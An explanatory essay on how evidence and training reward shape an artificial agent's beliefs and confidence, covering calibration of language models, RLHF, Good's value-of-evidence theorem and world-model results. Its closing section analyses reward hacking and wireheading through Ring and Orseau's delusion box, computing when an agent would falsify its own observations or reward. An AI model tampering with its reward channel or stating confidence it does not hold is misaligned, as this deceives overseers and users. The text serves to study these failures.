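# Evidence and reward as the basis of an artificial agent's beliefs and confidence

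## Beliefs, confidence and reward in an artificial agent

An artificial agent is a computer program that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot's controller, a game player, or a language model that answers questions and operates software. To act well, it needs some representation of the world. Its beliefs are what it represents as true or likely, and its confidence in a belief is the probability it assigns to that belief. Neither word implies that the program is conscious.

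An agent can form a belief because its observations support it, or because training rewarded the agent for holding or stating it. Evidence and reward often favor the same beliefs, since true beliefs tend to be useful and teachers tend to reward true answers. When they favor different beliefs, the agent can become sure of something that none of its observations support.

### Fact, evidence and reward

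A customer asks a waiter whether the soup contains nuts. The fact in question is whether it does. The waiter's tip is a reward, while the recipe card in the kitchen is evidence because what it lists depends on what went into the pot.

Suppose one soup in five at this restaurant contains nuts. The card lists nuts for 90 percent of the soups that contain them and, because of copying mistakes, for 5 percent of the soups that don't. The waiter sees almonds on the card. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after an observation, raises the chance of nuts from 20 percent to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82 percent.

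Now suppose customers tip well when they hear that the soup is free of nuts. They tip before anyone has eaten, so a good tip is equally likely whether or not the soup contains almonds. With equal probabilities, the same formula leaves the 20 percent unchanged. The waiter can learn from the tips what customers like to hear, but the tips are no reason to become more confident that the soups are safe.

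A reward can also be evidence for a claim if it depends on whether the claim is true, and not only on how someone reacts to it. If customers tipped after the meal, and only when nobody had fallen ill, the tip would depend on what was in the soup. It would then be evidence, though weak, since few customers have allergies.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from payments. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, sets it out as a loop. The agent receives an observation and uses it to update its internal state. Its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, picks an action. The world changes and returns a new observation, along with a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely, and the loop starts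 again. What the agent tries to raise is usually the total of present and future rewards, with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86.

An agent seldom sees the whole world. A robot in a maze, for example, sees only the corridor in front of it, and many corridors look alike. In Murphy's account, an ideal agent handles this by keeping a belief state, p(w | h), which gives the probability of every possible state of the world w given the history h of what the agent has seen and done. It revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The exact calculation is infeasible for all but small problems, so working agents approximate it.

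One approximation is a learned world model, which predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action in a given situation. *Dream to Control* (2019) describes an agent, Dreamer, that learns such a model from its recorded experience. The model encodes observations as a compact state and predicts the states and rewards that will follow from an action. Dreamer then learns its behaviour inside these predictions, by adjusting its actions toward the imagined sequences with the highest predicted value. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) says that the Dreamer model predicts observations, rewards, and whether the episode will continue. In a reinforcement learner, these predictions are the beliefs. If the model assigns a 95 percent probability to a door opening when pushed, the agent believes with 95 percent confidence that the door will open, and it can test this belief by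 pushing the door.

The reward signal is also distinct from the goal it stands for. Murphy retells the story of a government in India that paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Learning agents find similar ways to get reward without achieving the goal, which researchers call reward hacking. In the extreme case, called wireheading, an agent increases its reward by interfering with how it is measured instead of doing the task.

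### Belief in a language model

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). It writes by choosing one token after another. Researchers have to infer its beliefs from what it asserts and from the token probabilities that produced those assertions, because no part of the network is labelled "world model".

Philosophers disagree about whether an artificial agent's internal states count as beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a simple argument that they do. A model that can name the capital of France seems to know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. The paper then raises the difficulty that a state can carry information, as a tide table does, without being a belief. The standard of correctness for a belief is truth, and a network's internal states might have a different standard. *Standards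 for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) draws on decision theory and formal epistemology to propose conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like.

Smolin (2026) takes a more behavioural approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. He infers a degree of belief, expressed as a single number, from a model's outputs and tests whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. The number is a useful predictor for highly capable models, and predictability generally rises with capability. This is enough for belief in the modest sense of what the model treats as true, as shown by its further answers.

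### Four ways to read a language model's confidence

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia. How sure is it? Researchers get at this in four ways.

**Token probabilities.** The model assigns a probability to each token as it writes an answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies these probabilities to score the whole answer. Three tokens at 0.9 each give a score of 0.73, and a longer answer with the same probability per token would score lower. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) therefore uses the geometric mean, which stays at 0.9 however many such tokens there are. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can compare the probabilities of the option labels directly.

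**Agreement among repeated answers.** The researcher asks the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and uses the share of answers that match the most common one as a measure of the model's confidence. If seven out of ten answers match, the measure is 0.7. Semantic entropy refines this method by grouping answers that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the model spreads its answers over the groups.

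The researcher asks the model to write a number for how likely its answer is to be right. This takes little effort, and it works when the company that runs the model does not disclose token probabilities.

As the network processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list, h, and returns a probability. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the form p(correct) = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to questions whose answers they already know, so the probe depends on those answers as well as on the model.

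### Calibration

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70 percent of the claims it holds with 70 percent confidence should be true. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Ma and colleagues describe the standard way to calculate it, which is to sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers.

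ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

A model gives ten answers with 90 percent confidence and ten with 60 percent confidence, and gets six right in each group. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

A model can have a low ECE without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The same model got twelve out of twenty questions right. If it had stated 60 percent every time, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped identify the eight wrong answers. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is more sensitive to this problem. It is a proper scoring rule, so an agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.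 Stating 60 percent throughout would give an average Brier score of 0.24, and the model could get a lower, better score on these questions only by being more confident, on average, in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

This happens outside toy examples. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared measures of confidence on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28 percent right. Stated confidence, after calibration, had a lower ECE than agreement among ten samples (0.037 against 0.070), but the stated values clustered near the average success rate. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well on the measure the study used, and it had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.

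### Why the readings disagree

Different measures of a model's confidence mostly don't move together, as they would if they all reflected a single underlying confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 openly available models. Averaged over whole tasks and settings, the two correlated at 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Question by question, which is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to trust a particular answer, the average correlation was 0.135.

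One problem is that training shapes a stated number like any other text. Zhang and colleagues found an expected calibration error of 0.287 for the stated confidence of models trained to follow instructions, against 0.191 for their base models. The wording of the request also affects the number. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They also offered the models a bet on the same questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and passing scored nothing, so the bet was worth taking whenever the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. On questions where the models had stated at least 90 percent confidence, they still passed 26.8 percent of the time.

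Consistency across repeated answers does not guarantee correctness, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes. A model that has firmly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer "Sydney" ten times out of ten. Token probabilities have a different weakness. They measure how likely a particular wording is, so the score for "Canberra" can fall because the model divides probability among several phrasings of the same answer.

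Research on the networks' internals helps explain why stated confidence differs from other measures of confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted two probes in one 7-billion-parameter model, one to the model's actual accuracy and the other to its stated confidence. The probes' directions were almost unrelated at every layer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces stated confidence to a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

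Probes are often better calibrated than the probabilities a model states. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's written probabilities. However, activations do not directly reveal the truth. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested four models and found correlations of only 0.3 to 0.4 between stated and token-based confidence. In one of them, Google's Gemma 3 27B, the activations just before the answer predicted both measures, and neither measure added much to what the activations already contained. Both measures therefore seem to capture only part of the information in the activations.

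An internal state can strongly affect what a model does even when it is only weakly related to the facts. When Kumaran and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations from the low-confidence toward the high-confidence direction, the share of questions it declined to answer fell from 66.5 to 7.0 percent. Yet the same activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance.

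Researchers also have not settled which reading is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that earlier studies disagree, and shows that the best reading can change with the method of comparison even when the answers are identical. Much of this evidence comes from small open models or from older systems such as GPT-4o, and the largest models of 2026 may behave differently. It is worth checking which reading any claim about a model's confidence relies on.

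### Two ways of rewarding a language model

In the simplest use of reinforcement learning on a language model, the prompt is the observation, the answer is the action, and the reward is given after the answer is complete. Developers compute the reward in two main ways.

Correctness-only training, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives a reward of 1 for an answer that a checker verifies and 0 otherwise. It suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. In a common version, described by Ma and colleagues, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the update makes the right ones more likely. If the checker is reliable,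 the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, but it doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation.

Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from people's judgements. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides it into two steps. First, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score R, to their choices. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer 1 with probability

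e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

so a lead of one point means that about 73 percent would choose it. Then reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring answers, commonly with a penalty, as Murphy explains, for straying far from the original model. This is closer to the tip that comes before the meal. Where the people judging can check an answer, the reward depends on whether it is true. Where they can't, it depends on how the answer strikes them.

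An agent can become more confident whether its reward depends on the facts or on someone's reaction. Should its confidence follow the evidence even if something else earns more reward? How, step by step, does confidence stop following the evidence, and what can prevent this?

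## Whether confidence should follow evidence

A delivery robot comes to a bridge that, as far as it knows, is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge is safe and −20 if it isn't, and staying put is worth 0. The expected value of crossing is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, so the robot should stay.

An inspector now offers a free verdict that is right 90 percent of the time. If the verdict is "safe", Bayes' rule raises the robot's confidence to 0.9, and crossing is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. If the verdict is "unsafe", crossing is worth −17, so the robot stays and gets 0. The two verdicts are equally likely beforehand, so the robot can expect 3.5 with the inspection and 0 without it.

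A second robot is sure that the bridge is safe because the belief is pleasant or, for a machine, because training rewarded it. This robot crosses because it calculates that crossing is worth 10, but the actual expected value is −5. The inspector's report wouldn't change its decision, since with these payoffs any robot that starts out more than about 95 percent confident would cross even after hearing "unsafe".

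### The value of free evidence

The first robot's gain doesn't depend on these numbers. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected utility by waiting for free evidence, provided that it updates on the evidence by Bayes' rule and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

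Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces Good's three-page proof to a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. One person bets on a racehorse knowing only that the champion jockey will ride it, while another knows that and much else about the race. If a probability only describes how far some body of evidence supports a claim, both bettors can have the correct probability, and it is unclear why anyone should prefer the one based on more evidence. Good answered that more information raises the expected payoff, or at least never lowers it. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar proof in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson had published a forerunner in 1931.

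To follow the proof, write P(h) for the probability of a hypothesis h, and U(a, h) for the value of act a if h is true. Choosing at once is worth

max over a of Σₕ P(h) U(a, h)

Looking first, with e standing for the possible results, is worth

Σₑ P(e) × [max over a of Σₕ P(h | e) U(a, h)]

Both formulas add up the same possibilities. An agent that chooses at once must pick one act for all of them, while an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government setting tax rates. Giving each state the scheme that suits it best produces at least as much total income as a single national scheme, because every state could still have the national one. The two formulas give equal values only if one act is best whatever the result.

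The same reasoning supports updating by Bayes' rule. Judged by the robot's initial probabilities, its best plan is to respond to each verdict with the act that looks best after updating by Bayes' rule. Any other way of changing its confidence leads to acts that are equally good or worse.

The robot should ask the inspector because asking leads to better results on average, though not in every case. There is a 5 percent chance that the bridge is unsafe and the inspector wrongly approves it, in which case the robot would have been better off not asking.

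### When looking does harm

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof's assumptions. Gathering evidence must not change the facts that the decision depends on. He recalls a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner therefore has good reason to skip the experiment.

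Wishful thinking can have the same effect. Suppose the inspector is right only 60 percent of the time. After hearing "safe", a robot that updates correctly is 60 percent confident that crossing is safe. Crossing is then worth −2, so the robot stays whatever the inspector says and loses nothing by listening. A robot biased toward good news treats "safe" as 90 percent reliable and crosses. It hears "safe" half the time, so the free inspection lowers its expected value from 0 to −1. Good's theorem therefore does not cover an agent whose updating is biased toward reward.

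Skyrms also shows how little the theorem needs beyond this. The evidence doesn't have to arrive as a definite fact that the agent can put into words. It is enough that the agent regards the coming change in its confidence as learning, in the sense that

P(claim | my later confidence in the claim will be x) = x

It follows that an agent's present confidence equals the average of the confidence levels it expects to have later. The robot awaiting the inspector who is right 90 percent of the time passes this test, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A robot fails the test if it knows that a reward will leave it certain the bridge is safe, whether or not it is, because its confidence is 0.5 now and will be 1 later. If an agent can predict, on average, whether its confidence will rise or fall, something other than evidence is changing it.

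Some counterexamples don't involve any such bias. Ahmed and Salow imagine someone glancing at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. The person's eyesight is reliable only to within one position, so if the hand is at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so the glance supports "even" although the hand is at an odd position. In the same way, a glance at an even position always supports "odd". The person is then offered two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar. Neither is worth buying before looking, but after looking the person always buys the losing one. Since they know this in advance, they shouldn't look.

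The puzzle depends on the claim that people can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. Someone who could tell that their evidence was "52, 53 or 54" would work out that the hand was at 53 and win. Ahmed and Salow defend the claim but concede that it is disputed.

Other failures depend on how the agent makes decisions. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. An experimenter who is good at predicting choices put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the person would take it alone. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about its situation. Skyrms explains that an agent following this theory would refuse a free peek into the opaque box. It knows that after peeking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and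 that people who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty.

*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem also fails for some agents that hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) examines agents that judge an act by its lowest expected value over the range. It finds that free information can harm them if they have to act on it, but not if they can commit beforehand to ignoring it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists other exceptions, including Hirshleifer's 1971 finding that other people's responses to new information can leave everyone worse off.

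These are reasons not to look for evidence in particular situations. None of them justifies the robot's belief in the bridge, which it holds because believing was pleasant. The robot's problem is how it treats the evidence it already has.

### Accuracy as the aim

In Good's argument, evidence is valuable because of the payoffs it brings, so the argument gives little reason to follow the evidence when a false belief leads to a higher payoff than a true one. Another line of argument leaves out payoffs and takes accuracy as the aim of belief.

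Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, considers someone who is 60 percent confident in a claim and 20 percent confident in its negation, although the two numbers should add up to 100 percent. The Brier score, averaged over the two statements, gives a penalty of 0.10 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false. Confidences of 70 and 30 percent would give penalties of 0.09 and 0.49, so they are more accurate whether or not the claim is true.

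Joyce proved that for any set of confidence levels that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate in every possible world, on any measure of accuracy that meets his conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out later versions of the theorem, which assume a continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. These versions add that if a set obeys the laws, no other set is more accurate in every possible world.

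That establishes coherence, which is a much weaker requirement than following the evidence. A robot that has never seen a bridge can be 99 percent confident that it is safe and 1 percent confident that it isn't, and those numbers are coherent. In a footnote, Joyce set aside the question of how to revise beliefs on new evidence.

Other philosophers also developed accuracy arguments, including Richard Pettigrew, whose 2016 book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* uses them to defend a range of principles. One argument is that an agent that wants its future beliefs to be as accurate as possible, judged by its current beliefs, should plan to update by Bayes' rule. In the bridge example, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.09 for a robot that updates on the inspector's verdict, 0.25 for one that stays at 50 percent, and 0.5 for the one that is certain of safety. Pettigrew (2021), in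 *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, concludes from both practical and accuracy-based arguments that Bayes' rule is the only rational way to respond to evidence.

Bayes' rule needs a starting level of confidence, however, and reward can influence it. Suppose a robot starts out 99 percent confident that the bridge is safe because training rewarded optimism. One "unsafe" verdict from the 90 percent inspector lowers its confidence only to 92 percent, so it crosses. A second, independent "unsafe" verdict would lower its confidence to 55 percent and keep it off the bridge. A robot that starts at exactly 100 percent applies the rule just as correctly, but its confidence never changes.

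Philosophers also dispute whether accuracy can explain why evidence matters. Easwaran and Fitelson describe a person who knows that a trick coin has a 70 percent chance of landing heads, and who is 70 percent confident in heads but 60 percent confident in tails. Under the Brier score, every set of beliefs guaranteed to be more accurate has a confidence in heads other than 70 percent, which conflicts with what the person knows. Lowering confidence in tails to 30 percent would avoid that conflict, but would be less accurate if the coin landed tails. Joyce and Pettigrew have both replied to this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* outlines a broader defense, which derives the principles of evidential support from accuracy one at a time. Christopher Meacham objects that the derivations rely on different decision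 rules, which may be incompatible, and that some of those rules aren't purely about truth.

The accuracy arguments are strongest on coherence and fairly strong on updating. They leave the most room for disagreement about what confidence levels an agent should start with.

### Believing for the payoff

William James gave the classic defense of practical reasons for belief in *The Will to Believe* (1897). He thought a person may decide based on their hopes when a choice is unavoidable and important and evidence can't settle it. He also pointed out that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims, and that people can reasonably weigh them differently.

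Philosophers have since put this second idea into a formula. If believing a truth is worth R and believing a falsehood costs W, it is worth believing a claim outright when one's confidence in it is above

W / (R + W)

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of two people who are both 65 percent confident. For one, R = 2 and W = 3, so the threshold is 60 percent and that person believes. For the other, R = 1 and W = 2, so the threshold is 67 percent and that person suspends judgement. The robot's decision to cross has the same form, with a threshold of 20 / (10 + 20). The stakes change how much confidence an agent needs before it asserts something or acts on it, but not how much confidence it should have, so this part of James's view is compatible with letting evidence determine its confidence.

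In papers such as *No Exception for Belief* (2017), Susanna Rinard argues that deciding what to believe is no different from deciding what to do, so the benefits of holding a belief are reasons to hold it. The usual reply is that people can't believe something in exchange for a benefit. Offering someone money to believe that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge look any safer to them, and at best gives them a reason to arrange to be deceived.

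That reply is much weaker when the believer is a machine, because developers can use rewards to change what it treats as true. A better reply is to compare the expected results. The pleasant belief leads to an expected loss of 5 on a single crossing, while inspection leads to a gain of 3.5, so the pleasure would have to be worth more than 8.5 to make up the difference. If the robot comes to ten such bridges but is rewarded for its optimism only once, that reward would have to exceed 85. A belief affects every later decision that depends on it, and whoever rewards the belief seldom bears the consequences of those decisions.

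This doesn't show that the trade-off is never justified. It also doesn't affect the distinction that *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* draws between why we should care about having beliefs that fit epistemic norms and how a particular piece of evidence gives us a reason to believe a particular claim. Payoffs may explain why we should care about those norms and still be the wrong basis for deciding whether a particular bridge is safe.

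James also considered cases in which confidence helps to bring about what it predicts, as when a climber makes a difficult leap because he is sure that he can. An accurate forecaster would have to take this effect into account.

### Useful mistakes

Evolution may favor some false beliefs because they are useful. A commenter on Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, recounts Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator as 20 feet away when it is 30 feet away, and so runs sooner and lives longer. The commenter also points to Adrienne Prettyman's work on actual inaccuracies in human spatial vision that help people tell things apart.

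But the prey animal would be just as safe if it saw the distance correctly and ran at 30 feet, and it would then have the right number for other purposes, such as judging whether it could reach a tree first. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett apply a similar test in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009). They count a false belief as an evolved misbelief only if the belief itself is useful and a cautious way of acting doesn't explain the benefit equally well. Of the candidates they examine, only positive illusions pass, such as people's inflated views of their own abilities and prospects. This exception is awkward for the view that confidence should follow evidence, because it is a case of excessive confidence in oneself. Programs that learn by trial and error can also benefit from deliberate optimism about options they haven't tried.

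In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Donald Hoffman, Chetan Prakash and colleagues prove that a strategy of maximizing expected fitness without estimating the true state of the world consistently does better than one that estimates it. The advantage grows with the size of the perceptual space.

The losing strategy picks the single most probable state of the world and acts as if that state were certain. If the evidence makes it 60 percent likely that the bridge is safe, an agent using this strategy crosses, for an expected value of −2. An agent using the fitness strategy weighs both possibilities and stays, but the 60 percent it uses comes from the evidence. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility would also stay. The theorem is a good argument against discarding uncertainty, but it gives no reason for confidence to depart from the evidence.

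A more persuasive idea behind it is that perception has limited capacity, so an animal does well to use it on differences that affect survival. Shermer (2015) describes a beetle whose males recognize females by their size and their shiny, dimpled brown surface. This simple rule worked until people began throwing away beer bottles that looked the same. The males mounted the bottles until they died, and the species nearly went extinct. Shermer, who doubts Hoffman's theory, asks how more accurate perception could fail to be adaptive. The beetle's case suggests that more accurate perception can offer no advantage for a very long time if nothing new appears in the environment.

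### Models that need only predict reward

Developers of reinforcement learning agents face a similar choice about what to leave out. An agent's world model can't represent everything, and it may not need to if its only purpose is to help the agent earn reward.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. A planning agent works out how good a situation is with a calculation known as a Bellman update:

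value now = reward now + γ × (average value of the situations that may follow)

The average depends on the policy and on the model's predictions. A value function assigns a value to every situation. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they yield the same Bellman updates for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

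Suppose there are three rooms, worth 0, 5 and 10, and a door that opens onto the worthless room half the time and the best room the other half, for an average value of 5. A model that is certain the door opens onto the middle room, which never happens, also gives an average of 5. If this model is otherwise identical to an accurate one, the two are value equivalent for these values, and an agent would plan equally well with either.

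Grimm and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage, because an agent with limited capacity can use a simpler model without performing worse. They argue that the principle helps to explain the success of several programs, including MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play Go, chess and video games. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) contrasts the principle with classical methods, which don't consider what the model is for and may spend effort on irrelevant parts of the environment. The Dreamer agent has less freedom to invent a middle room, because its model must also predict observations, such as what the robot sees on opening the door.

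The false model gives the wrong answer when the goal changes. If the agent now cares only about reaching the best room, that room is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The true average is 0.5, but the model that predicts the middle room gives 0. In this example, only the true probabilities give the right answer for both goals. Every additional goal the agent has to plan for rules out some models that would otherwise be good enough.

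### Why many goals favor the truth

The same happens with an agent's confidence in a single claim. At the bridge, every confidence level below two thirds leads to the same decision, so reward can't distinguish a robot that is 10 percent confident from one that is 60 percent confident. Now suppose that the robot faces many decisions with different stakes. It can buy tickets that pay 1 if the bridge is safe, at prices spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it buys whenever the price is below its confidence p. Its average profit over all the prices is

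p − p²/2 if the bridge is safe, and −p²/2 if it isn't

Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on p, this is minus half the Brier score. The robot maximizes its expected profit by being exactly as confident as the evidence warrants. With an even chance of safety, it earns an average of 0.125 if its confidence is 0.5 and an average of zero if it is certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia's supplement describes Ben Levinstein's general account of this link between accuracy and good decisions, which builds on work by Mark Schervish. If an agent's decisions are varied enough, rewarding good decisions also rewards accuracy.

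Two theorems extend this idea from single claims to whole world models. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that stays close to optimal under a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which represents what influences what. If the agent is perfectly optimal under those changes, the model is exact. The beetle's rule would not stay close to optimal once the bottles arrived. The proof covers decisions that affect the agent's reward without altering the rest of the environment, as taking an umbrella doesn't alter the weather, and the changes must affect the variables that matter to the reward.

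*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, varies the goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and fixed transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to another. The agent must pursue goals that take several steps, and its success rate must never be too far below the best possible. Under these conditions, anyone who can watch the agent's choices can recover the transition probabilities.

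An agent's choices between goals can show how likely it takes an event to be. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door, and the agent must choose between two goals. It achieves the first if the door opens at most k times in 100 presses, and the second if the door opens more often. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches from one to the other at around k = 70, its behaviour reflects about a 70 percent chance that the door will open on each press. This estimate becomes more accurate as the goals cover more presses and the agent becomes more reliable. An agent that only has to get the next step right need not contain this information.

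*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, which is closer to the situation of a robot or a language model. None of these results implies that the agent has a separate, identifiable component that serves as its model. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, researchers use "world model" to mean many different things, and even a policy can contain one implicitly.

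The theorems offer limited reassurance because they apply to agents that are already competent over a wide range of goals or changes, and don't show that training on reward will produce such agents. They also concern information that an observer can recover from an agent's choices. An agent could choose as if the door opened 70 percent of the time and still state 95 percent when asked, if stating 95 percent earned more reward.

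They also don't cover an agent's confidence in its own answers. The probabilities they recover describe how the environment responds to actions, and don't ordinarily include the probability that a given answer is correct. The reasoning could extend to such cases if the agent's goals depended on its own reliability. For example, if a model could answer or pass, and the penalty for errors varied between questions, it would have to act on an accurate estimate of its chance of being right, as the robot does with the tickets. A model that gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else does equally well without such an estimate.

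## How an agent can earn reward by corrupting its own inputs

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work for electrical stimulation of certain brain regions. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces the word "wireheading" to such rats, which neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centers.

An artificial agent may be able to do something similar if it can affect the sensor, file or person that delivers its reward. The robot at the bridge could not change the inspector's verdict, but a more capable robot might rewrite the verdict before reading it.

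### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described an imaginary device that sits between an agent and the rest of its environment. At every step the agent takes an ordinary action and also writes a program, d, for this "delusion box". The environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

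At first the program leaves observations unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but it can find out by exploring. The box stands for any shortcut of this kind a capable agent might discover, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

Ring and Orseau's four agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. Such an agent starts with a probability for every computable environment, discards the environments its observations rule out, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run it, but the idealization is useful here because when one of these agents goes wrong, poor reasoning isn't the cause. The four agents differ in what counts as utility and in how they weigh the future.

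**The reward-seeking agent** adds up rewards between 0 and 1 over a fixed number of future steps. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1 whatever happens, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so this plan is worth at least P. Honest work earns r if the box exists. Ring and Orseau allow it the full reward of 1 if the box doesn't exist, so honest work is worth at most

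P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

The agent will therefore use the box once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to

P > 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. With r = 0.9, it is about 91 percent, so an agent that does well through honest work must be more confident that the box exists before it switches. The agent may switch earlier, because the calculation favors honest work. If honest work earned a reward of 0.5 whether or not the box existed, any P above one half would be enough. Exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary, so a high r only delays the switch.

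**The goal-seeking agent** gets a utility of 1 the first time its observations show that it has reached its goal. Each step of delay halves the value of that utility. Suppose that honest work takes five steps and the box can display convincing observations in two. Faking success is then worth at least P × 1/4 and honest work at most 1/32, so the agent uses the box if P exceeds 1/8.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. Each wrong prediction rules out environments that hold at least half of the remaining probability, so the number of errors the agent makes before it identifies its environment is roughly −log₂ of that environment's starting probability. Suppose that environments containing a box the agent can program to control its observations have a combined probability of 1/8, and that the true environment has a probability of 1/1,024.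 The agent needs about three errors to learn that there is a box and about ten to identify its exact environment. It will therefore discover the box first, and can then program it to show endless zeros, which it predicts perfectly. A language model rewarded for its own certainty has a similar shortcut, and some newer designs for predictors try to remove the incentive to take it.

**The knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant date. Because the agent wrote the box's program, the box's output can't help it tell apart environments that contain a box, so it needs observations of the outside world. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, which does not rule out its trying the box.

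### Who goes blind

The reward-seeking agent can falsify its reward and still see the world, because the reward is only one part of what it observes. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have no separate reward to falsify, so they must replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still reason and receive information.

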